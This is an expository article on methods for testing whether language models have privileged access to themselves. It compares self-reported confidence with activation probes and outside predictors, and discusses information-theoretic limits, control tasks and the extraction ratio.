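# Testing whether language models have privileged access to themselves: what probes and outside predictors can show

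## Self-reports, probes and outside predictors: what each has to go on

A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Users can ask it about itself, such as how sure it is of an answer, which of two options it would pick, or whether it knows a given fact. Its answer to such a question is a self-report. The report may draw on the model's internal computations as it processes the text, which ordinary users don't observe. Or it may draw only on general knowledge about which questions are hard and how language models tend to behave, in which case anyone with that knowledge could have made the same guess.

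Privileged access is an ability to know facts about oneself more reliably than a specified observer can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists privileged access among the field's core hypotheses, none of them rigorously proven. If the hypothesis holds, models could describe their own computations in plain words, which would take far less work than analysing those computations by hand. The survey finds evidence on both sides and concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions.

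Researchers commonly test for privileged access by comparing a model's report about itself with a rival prediction of the same fact. The rival prediction may come from a second model or from a probe, a small classifier trained to read the first model's internal numbers. This section uses the example of a model predicting whether it will answer a trivia question correctly.

### Activations

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave six openly available models about 60,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection. One question asks for the collective name of the four holy books of Hinduism. The target fact for every predictor is whether the model's answer will be correct. This is a fact about the model, so a predictor can use how often the model gets such questions right, even without any information about the Vedas.

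A model first turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the result. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the total after layer *ℓ* as

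*h*ℓ = *h*₀ + the sum, over layers 1 to *ℓ*, of (attention output + MLP output),

where *h*₀ stands for the initial numbers for the tokens. These running totals, and the other numbers that the model computes on the way, are its activations, also called hidden states. At the last token of the question they already reflect the whole question, although the model has not yet written a word of its answer.

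### Training and scoring a probe

For every question, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activations at that last token. They then let the model answer, always taking its most probable next token, and marked the answer right or wrong against a reference. This gave them a set of activation lists with labels. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They averaged the activations for all questions that the model answered correctly (*μ*₊) and for all those it answered wrongly (*μ*₋), and took the difference, *w* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋, as a direction in the space of activations. For a new question with activations *h*, the probe's score is

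score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / |*w*|,

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the activations lie on the side where the model's correct answers tend to lie.

The researchers set aside 10,000 questions to find the layer where this worked best, which was layer 76 for Llama 3.3 70B. They split the remaining questions into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The probe performed as well when trained on 2,560 labelled questions as on the full training set of more than 48,000.

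They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it answered wrongly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.826, so it ordered about 83 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

Researchers can train a probe on any fact for which they have labels, so a claim about what the activations reveal is ambiguous unless it names that fact. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same activations, one for the correct option and one for the option that the model will choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. The probe for the correct option was less accurate, but it was still right more often than the model's own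 answers.

### Eliciting a self-report

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained self-reports by prompting each model to state, from 0 to 100%, its confidence that it would answer the question correctly. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, they could compare these percentages directly with the probe's scores. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.580 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.502, about the level of chance, for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

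Low figures like these can have more than one cause. A model that writes "95%" after every question gets exactly 0.5, whatever its activations contain, because the score depends only on the numbers it writes. The probe also has an advantage because the experimenters trained it on thousands of labelled examples of this model's successes and failures, while the self-report relied on a prompt alone. Some researchers narrow that gap by training the model to state its confidence. Others ask it which of two questions it is more confident about and build a ranking from many such comparisons.

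The probe does not always outperform the model's stated confidence. On simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached an AUC of 0.913, while the probe, trained on trivia, reached only 0.835 at layer 76. But that result depends on the layer, since at layer 32 the probe's AUC on the same sums was 0.979.

### The possible observers

Privileged access is always access relative to somebody, so a test has to specify what the observer has to go on. The main possibilities, for the trivia example, are these:

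| What the observer has | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompt alone | A person who reads the question and judges how hard it is |
| The prompt and the output | A person or second model that reads the question and the answer, and judges whether the answer looks right |
| Many samples of behaviour | A second model that has trained on thousands of the first model's answers; or a program that collects ten or twenty answers to one question and checks whether they agree |
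| The activations | A probe |

The predictors in the first three rows are outside predictors because none of them has access to the target model's activations. The outside baseline is the best prediction any of them achieves, and a self-report must beat it to show an advantage.

Some observers do not fit into one row. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also built an assessor, a classifier that receives a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. It predicts from the prompt alone, but it was trained on a record of which questions Llama had answered correctly, so it had also learned from a large sample of behaviour. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.3 70B, a simple version of the assessor (logistic regression) reached 0.759, below the probe. A more flexible version that combines 150 small decision trees reached 0.853, above the probe and far above the model's own stated confidence.

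The order changed when the researchers tested the same trained predictors on questions about which country a city is in. The probe scored 0.880, the stated confidence 0.694 and the tree-based assessor 0.608. The assessor had apparently learned patterns in trivia questions that did not apply to the new questions. A ranking of the three predictors therefore holds only for the questions tested and for the way the probe and assessor were built.

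### Where the comparison comes from

The phrase "privileged access" comes from the philosophy of mind, where it covers claims of very different strength. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, gave them a common form: a person is in some way better placed than anyone else to know his own current mental states. Infallibility means that he cannot be wrong about such a state, and omniscience means that he cannot be in one without knowing it. Incorrigibility is weaker and means only that nobody else could ever show him to be wrong. Alston doubted that any of these holds for beliefs and desires. His example was a mother who keeps her daughter at home for fear of a rival, but sincerely says that she only wants to protect her. He found self-warrant the most defensible version. On this view, a person's belief about his own mental state is justified simply because he holds it, even if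 it may turn out false.

Alston mentioned a more modest claim that somebody who gives up on all of these could still hold, which is that people's reports about themselves just happen to be more reliable, in general, than other people's estimates. Researchers studying language models have taken up this claim because they can count how often a report and an observer are right, but can't settle by counting whether a belief is justified. They have also widened the subject matter beyond the current thoughts and feelings that Alston wrote about. In the trivia example, the target fact is whether an answer that the model has yet to give will be correct.

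The comparison with outside observers came from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what influenced their judgments. They could not tell from errors alone where the reports came from, so they also looked at what outsiders would guess. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long application file for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters independently varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant's likeability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility, then stated how much each detail had influenced each rating. The experimenters could calculate each detail's true influence by comparing ratings with and without it. A separate group of observers, who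 never saw the file, read one-line descriptions of the details and said how each would affect such ratings.

The two groups gave similar answers. Their average estimates correlated at .89 for likeability, .84 for sympathy, .99 for intelligence and .77 for flexibility. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, where the readers' reports correlated at .94 with the true effects and the observers' guesses at .98. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports had almost nothing to do with the true effects (−.31, .14 and .11), and the observers' guesses were no more or less accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories about what makes people seem clever or likeable, and that these theories are sometimes correct. They saw no need to assume what the psychologist Daryl Bem had called "a fount of privileged knowledge". They proposed a new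 criterion for awareness, that a report must be more accurate than the guesses of observers who have only a general description of the situation. By that standard, the readers' accurate reports about intelligence were not evidence of introspection, because the observers' guesses were at least as accurate.

The experiment is weak evidence for so strong a claim about people, because each correlation covers only five details. Critics who later reanalysed the data argued that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) still apply a similar criterion to language models, under which a report shows privileged access only if it depends on internal states in a way that the input alone does not account for. Otherwise the model may be predicting itself from the prompt, as Nisbett and Bellows's observers predicted the readers from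 a description.

### The argument in two versions

The reasoning behind these comparisons has the following form:

1. If a model has privileged access to a target fact, its report should predict that fact better than a rival without that access does.
2. The rival predicts the fact as well as the report does.
3. Therefore the report shows no privileged access to that fact.

When the rival is a second model, the argument runs like this for the trivia example:

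1. If Llama has privileged access to whether it will answer correctly, its stated confidence should separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than a second model's predictions do.
2. The second model, which has the questions and perhaps a record of Llama's earlier answers, separates them as well.
3. Therefore Llama's stated confidence shows no privileged access.

Binder and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this type in 2024. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed second model did.

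With a probe as the rival, the argument looks almost the same:

1. If Llama has privileged access to whether it will answer correctly, its stated confidence should separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than a probe on Llama's own activations does.
2. The probe separates them as well.
3. Therefore Llama's stated confidence shows no privileged access.

On TriviaQA the probe does more than the second premise asks, with 0.826 against 0.580.

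The second model never receives Llama's activations, and in that respect it resembles Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who had not read the file. The probe works directly on those activations, and the observers had nothing comparable, such as recordings of the readers' brains. The phrase "a rival without that access" in the general argument plainly describes the second model. Anyone who applies it to the probe as well has to say what access the probe lacks, because Llama must also compute its report from its own activations, which formally limits what the report can contain.

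## How activations limit what a self-report can contain

A model computes its report from its own activations, so a probe that made the best possible use of the same activations would always be at least as accurate as the report, whatever access the model had to its own states.

### The data-processing inequality

In the trivia example, let the target fact *Y* be 1 if Llama's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let *H* be all the activations from which Llama computes its report, and let *R* be the report, such as "80%". A test draws many questions from a collection, so *Y*, *H* and *R* vary from question to question, while the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same.

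Information theory measures uncertainty about *Y* in bits. If Llama gets half of the questions right, an observer who knows nothing else faces one full bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. Write U(*Y*) for this uncertainty, which textbooks call entropy, and U(*Y* | *H*) for the average uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows the activations. The mutual information is the reduction:

I(*Y*; *H*) = U(*Y*) − U(*Y* | *H*).

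One can add up what *H* and *R* together reveal about *Y* in either order, starting with the activations or with the report:

I(*Y*; *H*) + I(*Y*; *R* | *H*) = I(*Y*; *R*) + I(*Y*; *H* | *R*).

The term I(*Y*; *R* | *H*) is what the report adds for somebody who already has the activations. If *R* depends on *Y* only through *H*, it adds nothing and the term is zero. This remains true if the model picks its tokens partly at random, because a draw that has nothing to do with *Y* carries no information about it. No term can be negative, so

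I(*Y*; *R*) = I(*Y*; *H*) − I(*Y*; *H* | *R*) ≤ I(*Y*; *H*).

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing can lose information about *Y* but cannot add any.

The same limit holds for accuracy and for the AUC. An ideal probe predicts *Y* from *H* as well as any function of *H* could. The model computes its report *R* from *H*, so the report can match the ideal probe's score but cannot exceed it. This maximum score is the information ceiling.

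This undermines the version of the argument that compares the report with a probe. Its first premise requires a report with privileged access to do better than the probe, but no report can do better than an ideal probe. Even a model that could inspect all its activations and draw every correct conclusion from them would only match it. A report that matches an ideal probe contains everything the activations contain about the target fact, so a match is not evidence against access. The inequality does not limit the comparison with a second model in this way, and a good enough report can do better than that model.

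### Why the prompt contains as much information as the activations

The activations are themselves the product of a computation. With fixed weights, and with nobody intervening during the run, the prompt *X* determines *H* completely. The data-processing inequality then applies a second time:

I(*Y*; *H*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*).

So the activations cannot contain more information about the target fact than the prompt does, and anyone can read the prompt.

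Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised this problem for research on grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Other researchers had trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and took the probes' success as a sign that BERT encodes grammar. Pimentel and colleagues assumed only that no two sentences produce identical activations. In principle, one can then recover the sentence from its activations, so both contain the same amount of information about any grammatical property. By this measure, searching for grammar in the activations is pointless, because the result is known before anyone trains a probe.

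*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of that assumption for the type of network behind most current language models. The proof considers the distance between the activations that two different prompts produce at their last tokens. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random initial weights have zero probability of landing in it. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, and shows that ordinary training does not move the weights into the thin set. It also reports a comparison of about 5 billion pairs of real prompts, in which no pair had the same activations.

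Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt from the activations by trying candidate tokens at each position until the activations match. It rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt needs the activations at every position. Their proof implies that the activations at the last position alone identify the prompt, but they left an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the existence of a unique answer as settled and the computation needed to find it as the remaining difficulty.

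*H* and *X* therefore contain equal information, and in the trivia test that information fully determines whether Llama's answer is correct. Llama always chose its most probable next token, so the question determined its answer and whether that answer matched the reference. An ideal predictor could therefore reach 100% accuracy using either the activations or the prompt alone. As Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out, this ceiling would be lower only if the model chose its answers partly at random.

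In the Shannon sense of information used so far, no model has privileged access over somebody who reads its prompt, unless an experimenter changes the activations while leaving the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues require that the input alone not account for the report. No ordinary run could meet this criterion if the observer of the input had unlimited computation. But because they use small classifiers, they are in practice testing what a predictor of limited power can recover, and privileged access has to be a claim about what such a predictor can recover.

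### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures information relative to a predictive family *V*, the set of prediction methods an observer can use. The paper opens with the example of intercepted messages in an enemy's code. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to an analyst who cannot break it.

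Each method *f* in *V* takes an input *x* and assigns a probability to every possible value of *Y*. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value. A method that gave the truth a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and one that gave it 0.9 pays 0.15 bits. U*ᵥ*(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average penalty that any method in *V* can achieve with the input, and U*ᵥ*(*Y*) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

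I*ᵥ*(*X* → *Y*) = U*ᵥ*(*Y*) − U*ᵥ*(*Y* | *X*).

This equals Shannon's mutual information if *V* contains every possible function, but it can be far less if *V* is a smaller family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the case that matters for probes, where activations contain a lot of information about a fact but encode it so nonlinearly that a simple predictor can use very little of it.

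Processing can increase usable information. A program that deciphers encrypted messages adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it lets an analyst read the plans they contain. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to training data, describes it as consistent with the inequality, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. The second description is more accurate, because the inequality is a theorem about readers with unlimited computing power and still holds for them.

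Llama's layers make information about whether it will answer correctly easier to extract, much as deciphering makes a message readable. Suppose that *V* contains only linear classifiers, which add up their inputs using fixed weights. On questions about cities, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' linear probe reached an AUC of 0.880, compared with 0.672 for their linear assessor. On questions about the birth years of notable people, the AUCs were 0.708 and 0.583. They conclude that the activations hold a signal about the model's competence that is not present in the meaning of the question. If the prompt determines the activations, that cannot be true in Shannon's sense. Their comparison supports the narrower claim that a linear classifier can extract information about Llama's competence from its activations that it could not extract from the assessor's summary of the question.

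*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also describes a conditional measure, the information in one variable that is usable beyond what another already provides. With this measure, we can state what a test of privileged access is meant to detect. For an observer limited to *V*, the activations may add usable information about *Y* to what the prompt provides, although they add no Shannon information. A self-report shows an advantage over that observer if it passes on some of this extra information. The advantage depends on *V* and shrinks to zero as the observer becomes able to do everything the model does.

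A limited probe can also do worse than the report, because the model keeps processing *H* after the probe reads it and may turn information that the probe cannot use into a plain statement. On simple sums, Llama's stated confidence beat the probe trained on trivia. An ideal probe would have done at least as well as the stated confidence, so this one must have performed well below the best possible from *H*.

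### Why a real probe underestimates the ceiling

Pimentel and colleagues derived how far a real probe falls short. Let *q* be a probe that outputs probabilities, and U*_q*(*Y* | *H*) its average penalty in bits. Then

U(*Y*) − U*_q*(*Y* | *H*) ≤ I(*Y*; *H*),

and the gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Every real probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, and a better probe gives a tighter one. They concluded that researchers who want to know how much information is there should use the best-performing probe they can build, however complicated.

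Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how large the shortfall can be. They trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText, a system that assigns each word the same numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations identify the word, so in principle they contain at least as much information as fastText's numbers. But in six of the eleven languages, the probes on BERT did slightly worse. In Turkish, they left 0.36 of 3.03 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the probes on fastText left 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which was too limited for the probes on BERT to learn everything the activations contained.

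The same reasoning applies to TriviaQA, where the more flexible assessor outscored the probe of Llama's activations. An ideal reader of the activations could reconstruct the question and run the assessor on it, so the best score achievable from the activations is at least the assessor's 0.853.

One reason probes fall short is that they usually read activations from only one layer at one token. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried every fourth layer of their larger models, always at the last token of the question, and found little signal in the early layers. The best place to read depends on the target fact. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models' answers shift in conversation, cites earlier work in which signals of truthfulness were concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer, which a probe at the end of the question does not read. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*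 (2026) describes probes that read activations at the end of the prompt, at the last token of the answer and at the token after it, with an early token of the question as a control.

Results also depend on the form of the probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the difference between two averages to test whether a single direction in the activations separates right from wrong answers. They acknowledge that a nonlinear probe might predict better. About 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and adding more soon stopped helping. This finding applies only to that direction, because a more flexible probe can learn more from each additional example.

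A probe can also fail because its training examples differ from the test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the direction learned from trivia scored 0.499 for Llama 3.3 70B, which is no better than guessing. But when the researchers trained and tested a direction on the same question set, it performed decently on every set, including GSM8K. The activations therefore did contain usable information about success on GSM8K, but along a different direction from the one learned from trivia.

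Finally, the probe and the report may not draw on the same activations. In Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers then asked for their confidence in a separate run. The new prompt contained the question, the options and the model's chosen answer. The report was limited by the activations of this second run, because the model computed it from them. A probe placed just before the answer in the first run reads different activations. The report could be more accurate than that probe because the second prompt included the answer, or less accurate because the second run did not reproduce some of the processing in the first. The ceiling argument applies only if *H* includes everything that went into the report.

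### What labelled training adds

The ceiling assumes a reader who knows exactly how activations relate to the target facts. A probe approaches that knowledge by training on labelled examples, and the labels can supply information that the model never had. Suppose Llama's training texts included a faulty table of results from the 1948 Olympics. Llama answers questions about those games incorrectly but states high confidence, because nothing available to it indicates that the table was faulty. Its activations reflect the topic of the question, and a probe with enough labelled examples learns to give that topic low scores. The probe then predicts Llama's errors better than Llama's stated confidence does because the probe was trained on correctly labelled examples, not because Llama failed to read its own state.

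There is some evidence that real probes pick up topic effects of this sort. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared directions trained on different sets of questions and found that those from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another. They suggest that some of these directions capture features of one question set that happen to correlate with correct answers, rather than correctness itself.

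The direction learned from trivia seems to capture more than whether the model answers correctly. Some models wrote "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. The researchers labelled these replies as incorrect, just like wrong answers, yet the questions behind them scored lower on the probe than the questions answered wrongly. Since the labels don't explain this difference, the direction probably also tracks something that affects whether the model attempts an answer.

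If a model wasn't trained on the probe's labels, its self-report may be much less accurate than the probe because the model has poor access to its activations, doesn't know how the labels were assigned, or both.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also score well by memorising its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on the random tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

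| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large network does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in any organised way. Barez and colleagues give the usual interpretation, which is that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe used the property of interest or something incidental.

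Pimentel and colleagues rejected the contrast behind this check. They argued that if a probe can predict parts of speech from the activations, the activations contain that information, whether or not the probe "learned the task". They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. They are right when the goal is to estimate the ceiling, provided the probe is scored on examples it was not trained on. Selectivity instead indicates how much of the work the probe has to do itself. This matters for self-reports because a model is more likely to be able to use information that a simple probe can extract, though it may not use it.

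One weakness of this check is its assumption that random labels can only be learned by the probe, and never be encoded in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74% on a control task, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself learned very little.

Control tasks need some adaptation for self-reports. A probe can memorise a word's random tag and reuse it when the word recurs, but most trivia questions do not recur. If every question gets its own random label, a probe can learn nothing that helps on new questions, so it will score at chance on them. A more informative control gives the same random label to all cases in a group that the probe might recognise, such as all questions on one topic.

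*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed in a patching test, in which researchers copy the state into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the shuffled control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

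Passing such a control rules out one explanation of a probe's score. It does not show whether someone who had only the prompt could have predicted the target fact equally well, or whether the model's report uses the information the probe found.

### The extraction ratio

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tests whether models can report that an experimenter has altered their activations. For cases where a probe finds evidence of the change, he proposes to measure how much of it reaches the report:

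extraction ratio = (report's margin over chance) / (probe's margin over chance).

A ratio near 1 means the report recovers nearly all the information that the linear probe does. If the probe's margin is close to zero, the ratio is meaningless. Ferrara excludes such cases because a report cannot be faulted for missing information that nobody has shown to be there.

The report's margin and the probe's margin have to be on the same scale. Ferrara defines the report's margin as the rate at which the model reports a change when there was one, minus the rate at which it reports a change when there was none. The probe's margin is its accuracy minus 50%. Suppose a model reports a change in 70% of altered runs and 30% of unaltered ones. Its margin by Ferrara's definition is 40 points, but with equal numbers of both kinds of run its accuracy is 70%, only 20 points above chance. A probe with 90% accuracy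 has a margin of 40 points, so the ratio of the report's margin to the probe's would be 1 using Ferrara's definition and one half using accuracy. The correct ratio is one half, because it measures both margins by accuracy.

Ferrara warns that the probe's margin is only a lower bound, since a better or better-placed probe might recover more. In his experiments, the probes became more accurate when he read the activations at later layers. An underperforming probe makes the denominator too small, so the ratio tends to overstate how much of the available information the report recovers.

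The ratio also leaves out the outside baseline, and so cannot measure privileged access by itself. An invented example shows the difference. Guessing is right 50% of the time, the best outside predictor 65%, the model's report 70% and a probe on its activations 90%. The report recovers half of the probe's margin over chance:

(70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5.

But an outside predictor achieves 15 of those 20 points without the model's activations. Measured from the outside baseline, the report covers only a fifth of the distance to the probe:

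(70 − 65) / (90 − 65) = 0.2.

Both figures change if the rivals improve or do worse:

| Case | Outside baseline | Report | Probe | Share of probe's margin over chance | Share of distance from baseline to probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 65% | 70% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| A better probe | 65% | 70% | 95% | 44% | 17% |
| A better outside predictor | 69% | 70% | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| The probe ties with the report | 65% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
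| The outside predictor ties with the report | 70% | 70% | 90% | 50% | 0% |

In the last two rows, the self-report ties with another method at 70%. In one row it ties with the probe, so it recovers as much as the probe does and still scores five points higher than the outside predictor. In the other it ties with the outside predictor and no longer has an advantage over it.

The shares also depend on whether they are calculated from accuracy or from bits of information about the target fact. Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common, and that each predictor says only "right" or "wrong" and errs equally often in both directions. The outside baseline's accuracy of 65% then corresponds to 0.07 bits, the report's 70% to 0.12 bits and the probe's 90% to 0.53 bits. The report recovers 22% of what the probe does in bits, compared with 50% in accuracy. Measured from the outside baseline,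 it recovers 11% in bits and 20% in accuracy. Both units are valid, but shares calculated in different units cannot be compared.

Llama 3.3 70B's results on the questions about cities are close to the invented case. The AUC was 0.672 for the linear assessor, 0.694 for stated confidence and 0.880 for the probe, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence's margin over chance was 51% of the probe's, but its margin over the assessor was only 11% of the probe's. The second percentage is not meaningful on TriviaQA, because the better assessor outperformed the probe there.

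## Classifiers and models that see only the prompt

An outsider can guess whether Llama will answer a trivia question correctly by judging how hard the question is. An outsider may also be able to predict a fact that experimenters choose because it seems impossible to guess, such as whether the model's activations in a certain layer exceed some threshold. No training text mentions such a fact, but the prompt determines the activations, so a classifier that receives only the prompt may predict the fact as well as the model reports it. A correct report is therefore not enough to show that the model read its own activations.

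### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, tested reports of this kind. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Their sentences came from ETHICS, a collection that includes short first-person accounts of acceptable and unacceptable acts. They labelled each sentence in three steps:

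1. They averaged one layer's activations over all tokens of the sentence, which gave a list of numbers *h̄*.
2. They chose a direction *w* in the space of activations and calculated *a* = *w* · *h̄*, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction.
3. They assigned the label 1 if *a* was above the median for the sentences, and 0 otherwise.

They then gave the model a prompt containing a series of labelled sentences and had it predict the label of a new one. The prompt described the labels as scores of "the activation of your brain" but did not explain how the researchers had calculated them.

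Some of the directions had a moral meaning, because the researchers found them by training logistic regression to separate acceptable from unacceptable acts. Others came from principal component analysis, which finds directions without regard to meaning. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

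Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels more accurately as the number of examples grew. It did best on the moral direction, and better on early principal components than on late ones. A logistic regression classifier that received the activations was much more accurate than the model. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and report their internal activations, but only a small part of them.

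That classifier is a probe, so it cannot serve as an outside baseline. For the moral direction, an outsider who notices that sentences about kindness tend to have the label 1 can easily label a new sentence without knowing that the labels are related to activations.

### Predicting the labels from word embeddings

With the principal components, nobody knows in advance what the labels mean, so it is less obvious that they can be predicted from the text alone. Singh and colleagues tested this with classifiers that use only layer-0 embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to each token before its first layer. These numbers come from a fixed table, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. They averaged the embeddings of all tokens in a sentence, which also discards the word order, and trained a linear classifier on these averages to predict the labels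 that the first principal component of a later layer produced.

They did this for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They trained the classifier on 100, 200, 300 or 400 sentences from each sample of 500 and tested it on the rest. They then compared it with the language model at the same numbers of examples. Averaged over the layers, the classifier was usually at least as accurate as the model. Other principal components gave similar results.

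The classifier is not wholly independent of the model, because it uses the embedding table the model learned in training. An observer without the model's weights would need a different table. But the table contains no information about how the model processed a particular sentence, which is what the model is supposed to report. Averaging over layers is a bigger weakness. Ji-An and colleagues found that the accuracy of the reports varied by layer, so the model might beat the classifier in some layers even if the average doesn't show it.

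The result shows that the model's accuracy on this task does not require privileged access, but it does not show how the model reached that accuracy. Llama may have learned which words go with which label, as the classifier did, or it may have used the activations from which the experimenters computed the labels. Those activations vary with the words, so both methods could give similar accuracy. Singh and colleagues accept this limit and add that some other version of the task might still require privileged access.

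If Llama had outperformed the classifier, that would not have been good evidence of privileged access either. Llama can use word order and the meaning of the whole sentence, while the classifier has only an average over separate words, so Llama could do better just by getting more information from the text.

### Labels without meaning

To remove the outsider's easy strategy for the moral direction, Singh and colleagues kept the sentences but randomly shuffled the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" among them, then trained logistic regression on the shuffled labels. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had used random labels to check a probe, but Singh and colleagues used them to create a new target fact. The trained classifier still defines a direction in activation space, so every new sentence still has a position along it and a label of 0 or 1, but the direction no longer corresponds to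 anything a reader would recognise.

On these labels, both Llama models' accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the more common label. One possible objection was that the researchers had trained the logistic regression on fewer sentences than there are numbers in the activations, which leaves the direction poorly determined. At a reviewer's suggestion, they repeated the test with enough sentences, using a long-context version of Qwen 2.5 7B because the prompts were now too long for the Llama models. Its accuracy was again high for the moral direction and low for the arbitrary one.

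After shuffling, the sentence still determines the label, but a predictor can no longer use the sentence's meaning to infer it. Singh and colleagues explain that shuffling leaves the sentence with almost no information about the label, which is true only of usable information.

The drop in accuracy shows that the models' original success depended on the moral meaning of the labels. It is less clear that it shows a lack of access to activations, because an arbitrary direction is also harder to learn from examples. A simple calculation shows how much harder it can be. Suppose that a learner has perfect access to a layer's activations, which consist of *D* = 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and that these vary independently and equally, following a normal distribution. The learner receives *N* labelled examples and estimates the hidden direction as the difference between the average activations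 for the two labels, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did for their probe. If *c* is the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, then approximately

*c* = √(2*N* / (2*N* + π*D*)), and accuracy = 1 − arccos(*c*) / π.

The learner is correct about 54% of the time with 100 examples and about 58% with 400. So a model could have perfect access to its activations and still score close to chance, because it can't tell from the examples which direction the experimenters chose.

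Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a direction can be much easier or harder to learn than this calculation suggests. Ji-An and colleagues' results fit this, since the model did better on the components with more variation. Training a probe on the layer's activations, with the same number of examples as the model receives, tests whether a direction can be learned from that many examples. If the probe also fails, we can't infer anything about access from the model's failure. If the probe succeeds, the model's failure is evidence that it could not use information that was learnable from those examples.

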